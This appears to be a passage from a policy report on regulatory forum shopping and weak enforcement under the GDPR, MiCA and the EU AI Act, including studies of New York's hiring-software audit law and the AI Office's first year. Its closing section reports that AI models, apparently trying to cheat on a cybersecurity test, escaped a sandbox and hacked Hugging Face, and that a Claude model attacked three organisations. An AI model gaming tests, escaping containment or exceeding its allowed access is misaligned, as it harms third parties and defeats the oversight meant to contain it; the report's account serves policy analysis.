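The Austrian authority keeps a few powers of its own. It can handle a case that affects only Austria, take provisional measures when a matter is urgent, or act if the lead authority declines the case, as the city court of Rome, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), explained in a judgment on OpenAI. Otherwise it has to wait for the lead authority to write a draft decision before it can object that the draft is too weak. A slow lead authority may therefore protect a company better than a lenient one.

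A company with no main establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, relied on this rule when it fined Google €50 million in January 2019. Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, but that office had no decision-making power over the processing in question when the CNIL opened the case, according to the EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros*. The case concerned accounts created during Android phone setup. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

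Around the time of the fine, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which gave it access to the one-stop shop. The change came after the GDPR, but Google had been in Dublin since 2003, so it is weak evidence of forum shopping. The French case also makes forum shopping harder, because a company that wants an Irish supervisor has to move real decisions to Ireland, not just register an address there.

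### The Irish record

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the GDPR cases involving Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, among others, and it was slow in the GDPR's early years. In May 2021 it was leading 164 cases of EU-wide significance, 98% of them unresolved, according to a count by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group (TechCentral.ie, 2021). The commission had produced four draft decisions in three years. Since four is about 2% of 164, the ICCL probably counted every case without a draft decision as unresolved.

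The Irish Times' *Ireland is ‘worst bottleneck’ for enforcing EU data privacy law* reported that Spain's authority produced ten times as many draft decisions as Ireland's on a smaller budget. Ireland's delays affected people in other countries too, because 21% of the complaints that authorities referred to each other went there, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data watchdogs fail to police Google, Facebook and Apple*. The ICCL's *Europe’s enforcement paralysis* (2021) described authorities across the EU, not just Ireland's, as underfunded and short of technical investigators.

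The other authorities evidently thought Ireland was lenient as well as slow. In 2023 the ICCL found that Ireland had finished only eight big investigations in almost five years, and that the EDPB had imposed tougher measures in 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide investigations (Irish Legal News' *Ireland remains ‘enforcement bottleneck’ for GDPR*). For example, Ireland had wanted a much lower fine for WhatsApp than the €225 million it eventually imposed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The EDPB had overruled only one other country in this way, once, according to The Independent's *75% of Irish data watchdog’s GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled*.

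The Irish data protection authority has argued that large investigations take time because its decisions have to survive in court, and that its fines made up about two thirds of the European total in 2022. Its largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023, is weak support for that defence, because the authority had proposed no fine and the European Data Protection Board insisted on one. However, no other authority objected when it fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. A company that moved to Dublin today to get smaller fines would be relying on outdated information, although its case might still be slow.

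Google and Facebook chose Dublin too early to have been shopping for a lenient GDPR supervisor, even for the years when the Irish authority looked most lenient. Google had been there for nine years, and Facebook for about four, when the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. An older directive already tied a company to the data protection law of the country where it was established, so leniency may have played some part. But PPC Land, a trade publication, names tax as the reason American firms chose Dublin, and that is the simpler explanation. The GDPR may have given them a new reason to stay.

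The EU has since tried to make a slow lead authority less useful to companies. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 sets procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases and applies from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). According to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, the regulation responds to delays and to differences between national procedures, and covers only cases that begin after it applies. Pasek's *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement* (2025) reports that the version negotiators agreed before adoption gives an authority 15 months for an investigation, with up to 12 more if the case is complex, and 12 months for a simple case. Companies will still be able to influence which authority leads their cases.

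### OpenAI in Ireland and Italy

OpenAI set up in Ireland after the GDPR took effect, so the timing does not rule out forum shopping. When it launched ChatGPT, it had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act, and Italy's authority, the Garante, did. The dates below come from the Rome judgment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | Data breach at ChatGPT |
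| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms its Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens proceedings that can lead to a fine |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the Garante's decision |

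The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, training its models without showing a legal basis and having no system to check users' ages, among other things. It kept the case on infringements it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sent Ireland the file on those still continuing.

The court annulled the fine without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says that a company that creates a main establishment in the EU during a proceeding can benefit from the one-stop shop, and that the pending case then moves to the new lead authority. The competent authority can change until there is a final decision. The opinion says that such questions "mainly" concern continuing infringements. The Garante read this as limiting the rule to such infringements, but the court read it as meaning only that these cases are more common.

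The court also objected to the Garante's distinction on practical grounds. A judge would have to decide whether each infringement had ended, which is part of the merits, before knowing which authority was competent. Different authorities could then handle parts of the same case, as happened here. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

*Establish, Then Escape?* argues that this is unconvincing because the court never explained how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland could not, the move left no data protection authority with power over the case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) assumes instead that the file "merely changes hands". The EDPB's opinion supports the law firm's view, since it says that the proceeding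 continues under the new lead authority. But the opinion is not binding, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point.

An earlier case suggests that the scholars' worry is realistic. TikTok set up in Ireland while the Dutch authority was investigating it. Like the Garante, the Dutch authority dealt only with the infringement that had already ended and left the rest to Ireland. In 2021 it fined TikTok €750,000 for that infringement, a privacy statement available only in English. The Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million in 2023 over children's data, but its investigation covered only the last five months of 2020, after the Irish company had taken over. The move may have protected TikTok's earlier conduct, but it did not give TikTok a supervisor that imposed smaller fines.

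Only the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante could still appeal at that point, but there has been no public sign of one since.

OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary four days after the breach and six days before the Italian ban, so it had probably planned this before either. The dates therefore do not show that it chose Ireland to escape Italy's regulator. Ireland's tax rate, language and workforce explain OpenAI's choice as well as they explain Google's.

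However, the judgment gives other companies a reason to do deliberately what OpenAI may have done by chance. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country, and how quickly a company gets recognition there, as "a strategic lever for risk management". About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that if DeepSeek got one recognised a month before the first fine, all of those cases would end under the court's reasoning. DeepSeek would have to plan well ahead, since OpenAI waited almost eleven months for recognition.

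### Crypto-asset licences in Malta and Poland

Crypto-asset companies can choose a supervisor more directly. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a company licensed by one national authority can serve customers in every member state. One lenient authority can therefore let a poorly run company into the whole EU market.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial supervisors, reviewed how Malta had licensed one such company and published the results on 10 July 2025. According to BusinessNow.mt, Malta fully met expectations on resources and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on licensing, because some material issues were still unresolved when the company got its licence. The reviewers wrote that it was "unclear" why Malta had not used the licensing process to get key deficiencies fixed first, according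 to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*.

Malta's regulator, the MFSA (2025), welcomed the review as confirming that it was "largely meeting expectations" and noted that Malta had regulated crypto-assets since 2018. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that ESMA also advised all other national authorities issuing licences to pay attention to certain aspects of the process, so ESMA may not have thought the problem was limited to Malta.

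The review is decent evidence of leniency in one case, which a staff shortage does not seem to explain. It doesn't show why the company applied in Malta, so it is not evidence of forum shopping. Some companies were probably already there under the 2018 rules, which came five years before the EU adopted MiCA.

Poland has the opposite problem, because nobody there can issue a licence. President Nawrocki vetoed the necessary law for the third time on 11 June 2026. He had argued that earlier versions overregulated the market and could drive Polish companies abroad, while the government said the law would protect consumers from fraud, according to Parkiet's *Spór o ustawę o rynku kryptoaktywów powraca do Sejmu* (2026). The Sejm failed to override the veto on 4 September (Money.pl's *Sejm nie odrzucił weta. Rząd złoży ustawę po raz czwarty?* (2026)). The government then planned a fourth, stricter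 bill for October, according to Interia Biznes' *Kolejne starcie o kryptoaktywa. Rząd nie odpuszcza i zapowiada następny projekt ustawy* (2026).

Since 1 July 2026, companies have needed a MiCA licence to offer crypto-asset services in the EU. The lawyer Anna Sekura-Konopka said in an interview that operating without one carries severe penalties, but that nobody in Poland can impose them (PCh24.pl's *Za późno na ustawę o kryptowalutach?* (2026)). Many Polish companies already had licences from other member states and could serve Polish customers from there. Others could work as agents of licensed foreign companies. Their customers will have to take complaints and claims abroad, which usually costs more.

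These companies moved after the rule was made, but mainly because they could not get a licence at home. Their choice of country is better evidence of whether they wanted a weaker supervisor. The Polish exchange Kanga was considering Latvia because of its MiCA-friendly institutions, fast procedures and relatively low fees, according to Digital Today, and Bird & Bird's *The MiCAR Impasse in Poland* mentioned licences in "more accommodating" countries as an option. This is the closest any of these cases comes to forum shopping. Even so, a company can want a fast decision and low fees without wanting to break the rules, and "friendly" could mean helpful or lenient.

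*Regulation Without Recourse*, an analysis by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, calls the veto an "export subsidy" for other countries that issue licences. That seems right, because where companies need a licence, a country without an authority loses both the companies and its influence over them, while its residents depend on a foreign supervisor.

### What remains under the AI Act

No company is publicly known to have chosen a country for its lack of an AI supervisor. The AI Act gives companies less reason to do so than the GDPR does. Most AI systems need no licence, and the Act has no comparable one-stop shop, as the website Shadow AI Watch notes. Each national authority can act against systems on its own market, wherever the provider is based. If a company in Greece, which had no AI authority in June 2026, sells emotion-scoring software to a German employer, the Bundesnetzagentur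 can investigate. The employer can't easily choose its supervisor either, because its staff work in Germany.

One active authority can also affect the rest of the EU. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a dangerous system breaking the rules can require the provider to correct it, and the correction must apply throughout the EU. If the provider refuses, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other states. If neither the Commission nor another state objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, the other states must take similar measures. The Greek company might keep its Greek customers, since Greece would have nobody to enforce the ban, but it would risk losing the rest of the EU market.

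A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it sells a high-risk system there, and it can choose the country. The representative keeps the system's documents and must give them to any national authority that asks, so the choice of country matters much less than the choice of main establishment does under the GDPR. It could matter if an authority from another country wants to search the representative's office, because it would need help from the country where the office is, and that country may have no one to provide it. For general-purpose models, the representative deals with the AI Office, so its location makes little difference.

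Choosing a certifier is more like choosing where to license a crypto-asset firm, because a certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU. Only some high-risk systems need a certificate, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices. The provider can generally choose any certifier approved for that type of system.

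A scandal over breast implants shows what can go wrong. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse used a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. The company was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

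No good evidence shows that the manufacturer chose TÜV because it expected leniency, so the scandal is a poor example of forum shopping. The rules were weak. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that they did not generally require a certifier to make surprise visits or test products unless it had signs of a problem. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory for medical devices. The AI Act also lets the Commission and other states object before a newly approved certifier starts work. A state without a notifying authority cannot approve certifiers, so a provider looking for an easy certificate would need a country with a lenient authority.

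Companies could also gain something by looking for the least demanding regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which they develop and test AI systems under an authority's guidance. A company that follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the AI Act, although it remains liable for harm to others. Authorities and certifiers elsewhere must also take the sandbox's final report positively into account. However, it is unclear whether the protection from fines binds authorities in other countries.

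A company needs no approval to launch first in a country without a supervisor, so this is the easiest option. It makes little sense for a large online service, which earns money by reaching as many people as possible. When Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023, it left out the whole EU for two months instead of starting in a few member states. Launching country by country suits software sold to one employer at a time, because the vendor can turn down customers in Germany.

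The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also seems to reward an early launch. Providers don't need to look for a weak supervisor to gain it, because a launch in any member state counts, including one with a well-staffed authority.

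## How companies behave when nobody checks

Most companies will not move to another country to avoid an AI supervisor. Those in a country without one must decide whether to spend money on a duty that nobody enforces. Research on two earlier laws, New York City's rules on hiring software and the GDPR, suggests that some companies act when a law takes effect, even without much enforcement. It also shows that it is hard for outsiders to tell who has complied.

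### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the standard economic model of deterrence, a company compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected penalty for breaking it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that an authority catches and punishes the company.

Suppose a company with €10 billion in annual turnover sells an image generator that runs on another company's model. The AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on every generated image, and the maximum fine for leaving it out is 3% of turnover, or €300 million. Adding the marks would cost the company €10 million. The table shows the expected penalty if the authority imposes the maximum fine or a tenth of it.

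| Chance of a fine | Expected penalty, fine of €300 million | Expected penalty, fine of €30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €0 |
| 1% | €3 million | €300,000 |
| 20% | €60 million | €6 million |

With the maximum fine, complying is cheaper once the chance of a fine exceeds about 3.3%. With the smaller fine, the chance would have to exceed about one in three, so even 20% is too low. The smaller fine is probably more realistic, since authorities such as Slovenia's have kept their fines far below the GDPR's maximum.

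In principle, a government can make up for having few inspectors by setting high fines. In *Privacy & market concentration*, a study of how websites reacted to the GDPR, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) note this trade-off and observe that the GDPR relies on large fines. The AI Act relies on them even more. But high fines can't make up for having no authority at all, because the chance of being fined is then zero.

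### What the formula leaves out

A company that expects no fine may still comply because its customers insist on it. If a newspaper group will only buy an image generator that marks its output, and the contract would bring in €12 million in profit, spending the €10 million to comply is worthwhile. Concern for reputation can have a similar effect, but mostly when the public can see a breach. Customers may notice that a chatbot never says it is a machine, but they are unlikely to find out that the company scores its employees' emotions.

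The formula also uses a fixed chance of a fine, but a company has to guess what will happen over several years. An authority set up later may be able to punish earlier breaches, and a competitor might sue in the meantime.

Changing a finished product usually costs more than building it correctly. If adding the marks later would cost €15 million instead of €10 million, then, leaving fines aside, a company can expect to save money by waiting only if it thinks the chance of eventually having to add them is below two-thirds. A company that expects its government to be a year late should therefore comply now, while one that expects the EU to postpone or weaken the rule has a reason to wait. The AI Omnibus, which did both for some duties, probably made waiting look more sensible.

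Liability can also discourage companies from complying with a duty to publish embarrassing information, because publishing it may help people sue them. This seems to have happened in New York.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to a natural test of an AI duty with hardly any enforcement. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers using such software must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, delayed it twice. The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement.

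For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students that autumn to look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

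The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for missing documents, some innocent and some not. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping an audit private because publishing it looks risky. It may send notices by email or post, or may have put the documents somewhere the students did not look. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell from missing documents whether a company has broken the law.

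The problem comes mainly from the city's definition. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software but only one may need an audit, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs to comply with the law, and a job seeker could not have told it apart from an employer that ignored the law.

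The fines are small, at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, whereas a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. An employer with a bad audit may therefore prefer to risk the fine than publish it. The published results fit this explanation. Auditors divide each group's success rate by that of the most successful group, and US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the tools may have been fair or the auditors may have measured badly.

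There is some evidence that customers' demands matter. In the law's first month, the researchers found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that the law did not cover. These vendors faced no fine, so the most likely reason for their audits is that employers wanted an audited product.

Published audits were still rare a year later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, while more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The gap exaggerates the problem, since much of that software probably falls outside the law and not all of those companies hire in New York City. But six researchers needed hundreds of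 hours to find the audits because the city keeps no public register. Some employers or auditors also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

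The agency relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published in 2024. The absence of known complaints doesn't show that employers were behaving well, because candidates rarely know that software has scored them, and the hotline would probably have lost most complaints anyway.

The agency had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, DLA Piper reports. These findings are better evidence of non-compliance than the missing documents, because these employers had accepted that they should publish something. However, the problems were only potential, and several could belong to the same company. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

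New York City employers who ignored the law in 2023 may now face a greater risk of being fined. The agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A month later, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and prepare a response before the agency contacts them. Law firms benefit when clients worry about enforcement, but the advice shows that the estimated chance of a fine can change quickly without any change in the law.

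New York had an authority the whole time, so employers could not be sure of escaping a fine. That should make them more likely to comply than companies in a European country with no AI authority. But New York's fines are far smaller than the AI Act's, which should make employers there less likely to comply. Low fines and weak enforcement both tend to reduce compliance, so the New York evidence cannot separate their effects.

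### Websites after the GDPR

The GDPR is a better test in one respect, because researchers can directly observe which outside companies receive data from a website's visitors. Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them look like a visitor from France. The outside companies, which the study calls vendors, supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

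Just before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May, the average website used 14.5 vendors. A week later it used 12.4, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of the fall happened within days of the deadline, so most of the websites that cut vendors seem to have waited until the last moment, though they still acted before anyone had fined a website over its vendors.

The effect faded, and by early December the average number of vendors was back to its old level or slightly above it. The number of advertising vendors, the type regulators criticised most, fell by 24% at first and was still 6% below its starting point at the end of the year. Regulators issued critical reports but did not fine this industry until December 2020, when France's CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

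Johnson and colleagues consider it possible that websites switched their trackers back on because they saw that nobody was checking, but could not measure what websites expected. Only a third of the broken links between websites and vendors came back, and most of the recovery came from websites adding vendors they had not used before the GDPR. Use of vendors had also been growing before the law, and that trend alone could explain about a fifth of the recovery. The study had no group of websites unaffected by the GDPR to compare with, so its figures for the first week are more reliable than those for December.

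The best evidence that enforcement mattered is that websites cut vendors again in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry introduced a revised system for obtaining consent, and in spring 2021, when a CNIL enforcement deadline arrived. Two events cannot prove much, but they are consistent with companies responding when they expect someone to check.

The study gives no clear answer on whether stricter regulators had more effect. It measured strictness with a 2008 survey that asked organisations handling personal data how their national regulator compared with others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. Websites in stricter countries added back fewer vendors by December, but they had also cut fewer in May. The differences were modest, and strictness had no statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for other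 characteristics of the websites. The survey was done ten years before the GDPR applied, so it may be too old to reflect what companies expected in 2018.

Public attention seems to have mattered more. Websites used fewer vendors when people in their visitors' countries were looking up the GDPR, though this link was weaker where the regulator was strict. The researchers suggest that companies may expect a lenient regulator to act mainly when the public is interested, and a strict one to act regardless.

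The GDPR's formula for fines may also have shaped the response. Websites with a small share of EU visitors cut roughly twice as many vendors as those with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues point out that the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a website with few European visitors risks a large fine for the sake of a small market. The AI Act also ties maximum fines to worldwide turnover, so foreign companies with little European business may be among the most careful to comply, or may leave the EU market.

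GDPR may have changed other technologies less. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) examined third-party trackers in Android apps in the UK and found no large effect. The average app contained a similar number of trackers before and after the law took effect, and 15% of apps still had more than ten.

### Compliance on the surface

Websites also adopted the parts of the GDPR that visitors could see. The share with a tool for cookie notices or consent rose from 9.5% to 17.1% during 2018. But most websites that asked for consent made accepting much easier than refusing, and many loaded trackers before the visitor answered. Regulators in Ireland and the Netherlands said this broke the rules and found it was still widespread in 2019.

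Johnson and colleagues describe an industry that set its own standards while nobody enforced the official ones. It makes sense for each company to do what its competitors do, because a regulator with few staff is likely to start with a company that breaks both the law and the industry's habits. By the time an authority is ready to act, it has to change the practice of a whole industry, and each company can say that the others do the same.

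### What companies have done about the AI Act

Nobody seems to have independently measured how many companies comply with the AI Act's bans, its literacy duty or its transparency rules. Most of the available figures come from firms that sell training or compliance services. Protiviti's *From Obligation to Opportunity* cites an April 2026 report by Vision Compliance in which 78% of organisations had taken no meaningful steps towards compliance. It also cites a survey by DataCamp and YouGov in which 42% of enterprises gave basic training at scale; DataCamp sells such training. "Meaningful steps" could also refer to high-risk duties that do not apply until December 2027, so the 78% is weak evidence of current breaches.

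The deterrence model predicts the least compliance with the AI literacy duty. No authority was going to enforce it before August 2026, and Article 99 does not list it among the duties that carry their own fine, according to a vendor's blog post, MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*. An official of an Irish regulator said at a public event that the duty would not be enforced on its own, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission’s AI Literacy Q&As*.

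IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that many companies started their training programmes before the duty applied. Training is fairly cheap and helps a company with data governance, risk management and human oversight, so these early programmes are weak evidence that companies will obey an expensive rule without supervision. The existence of a programme also does not show whether employees learned much.

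Compliance with the transparency rules should be easier to measure than compliance with New York's hiring law. A tester can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as a machine, or check a generated image for a mark, without the company's cooperation. For emotion scoring at work, outsiders face the same problem as with New York's law. An employer that mentions no such software may have none, may have decided that engagement is not an emotion, or may be using banned software in secret, and only someone with the power to demand documents can find out which.

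### The cost of having nobody to ask

An authority also answers companies' questions, and companies in a country without one lose that help. Danish industry complained about this when the transparency duties began. The literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act illustrates the problem. Crowell & Moring's *Employer AI Literacy Obligations Under the EU AI Act* describes the article as neither specific nor concrete about how to comply. Many organisations started training staff without knowing whether it was enough, according to Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*. The European Commission published its questions and answers on the duty in May 2025, three months after it took effect.

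Companies most needed to know whether national authorities could later penalise earlier breaches of the literacy duty. Ropes & Gray reports that the Commission, when asked, replied only that the prohibitions had applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission did confirm that private lawsuits were possible before regulators could act.

When companies have no authority to ask, a cautious one may stop using legal software while a bolder competitor keeps using software that is illegal. A careful employer might switch off software that only checks whether employees are looking at the screen, which is probably legal, and the vendor would lose a sale for no public benefit. Another employer might keep software that infers boredom from faces because its own lawyer advised that boredom is not an emotion. A large company can at least pay for a detailed legal opinion, which a small one may not be able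 to afford, but no lawyer's opinion binds the authority that is eventually set up.

Guidance would not solve everything. Even after New York's agency published rules and answers to frequent questions, employers had great freedom to decide that the law did not cover them. But late or missing guidance makes it harder for companies to judge how much to spend on compliance. Companies that designed their training in early 2025 were trying to meet a duty to "ensure" a sufficient level of AI literacy. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy* explains that in July 2026 the AI Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development of" literacy. The companies that had spent the most to meet the stricter wording could therefore have spent less.

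## The AI Office before and after it gained its powers

The AI Office was already in place as the named supervisor for developers of general-purpose AI models when their duties began on 2 August 2025. For the next year, however, the Commission could not demand documents from them, test their models without their consent or fine them. This gap, one of those the legislator had planned, ended on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

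### What developers had to do from August 2025

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model and to keep the file ready for the AI Office. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and to inform those companies, unless the model carries systemic risk.

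Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack, track serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reporting duty was rare when it took effect. In July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

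Anyone can check whether a company has published a training summary, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's word about whether it tested a model properly or could stop a thief from copying it.

### The Code of Practice

The two articles give little detail on how much testing or security is enough. That detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for those with systemic-risk models. Companies that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

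*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information.

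Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what level of risk it will not accept. It then reports to the AI Office on each model before release. The framework must also name the people responsible for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department that includes the AI Office, divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving independent assurance that the arrangements work. The report says this part of the commitment most needed clarification. It came out in October 2026, so companies were still getting basic guidance on their responsibilities fifteen months after the Code appeared.

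### What developers did in the first year

The best evidence of non-compliance concerns the training summaries. By August 2026, many developers had published only thin summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Not every missing summary was a breach, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and by September Uuk had reported concerns in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* about whether the company had complied.

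Euractiv reports that some developers had also left the Commission's informal questions about copyright unanswered. This is more telling than the missing summaries, because these companies knew the supervisor was interested in them and evidently decided they could wait. They also had a reason to stay quiet, since a detailed summary can help authors and publishers sue, much as a published bias audit could help a rejected job applicant in New York.

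There is less evidence on safety. The companies that signed the chapter committed to writing frameworks, but the AI Office could not demand the test results behind them, and no outsider seems to have measured how well the companies followed their own rules. The AI Office did have some informal influence through a taskforce where it met signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes the taskforce's fourth meeting. One topic was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. The AI Office told the companies that they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. This guidance was welcome, but the discussion took place on 17 July 2026, almost a year after the duties took effect.

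### Was the year without powers a good idea?

Companies had a fair case for extra time. The Code came out 23 days before the duties began, which was too late to redesign a testing programme for a frontier model. The Commission had also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The AI Office needed time too, to hire people and write procedures that would withstand a court challenge. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler recalls the Office's approach that year as very cooperative. His firm represents model providers, so he would naturally value that, but a new supervisor probably learns more from companies that are not yet preparing for a lawsuit.

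These are good reasons to delay fines but much weaker reasons to delay the power to ask for documents. A company that has written its technical documentation can hand it over easily, and the AI Office needed to find the companies that hadn't. The legislator could have let the Commission demand information from August 2025 and impose fines a year later, but it delayed both powers until the same day.

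In the year before the AI Office gained its powers, developers released several generations of models, and the testing and security practices they chose became standard before anyone could inspect them. The same happened with cookie banners in the GDPR's early years.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other people's computers. The models got out and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that they were trying to cheat on the test and that they stole no customer data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands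 of automated actions over a weekend.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it announced the attack on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

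Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. The official is more likely to be right about the Commission, because other reporting confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office, but Benifei may well have been right about everybody else.

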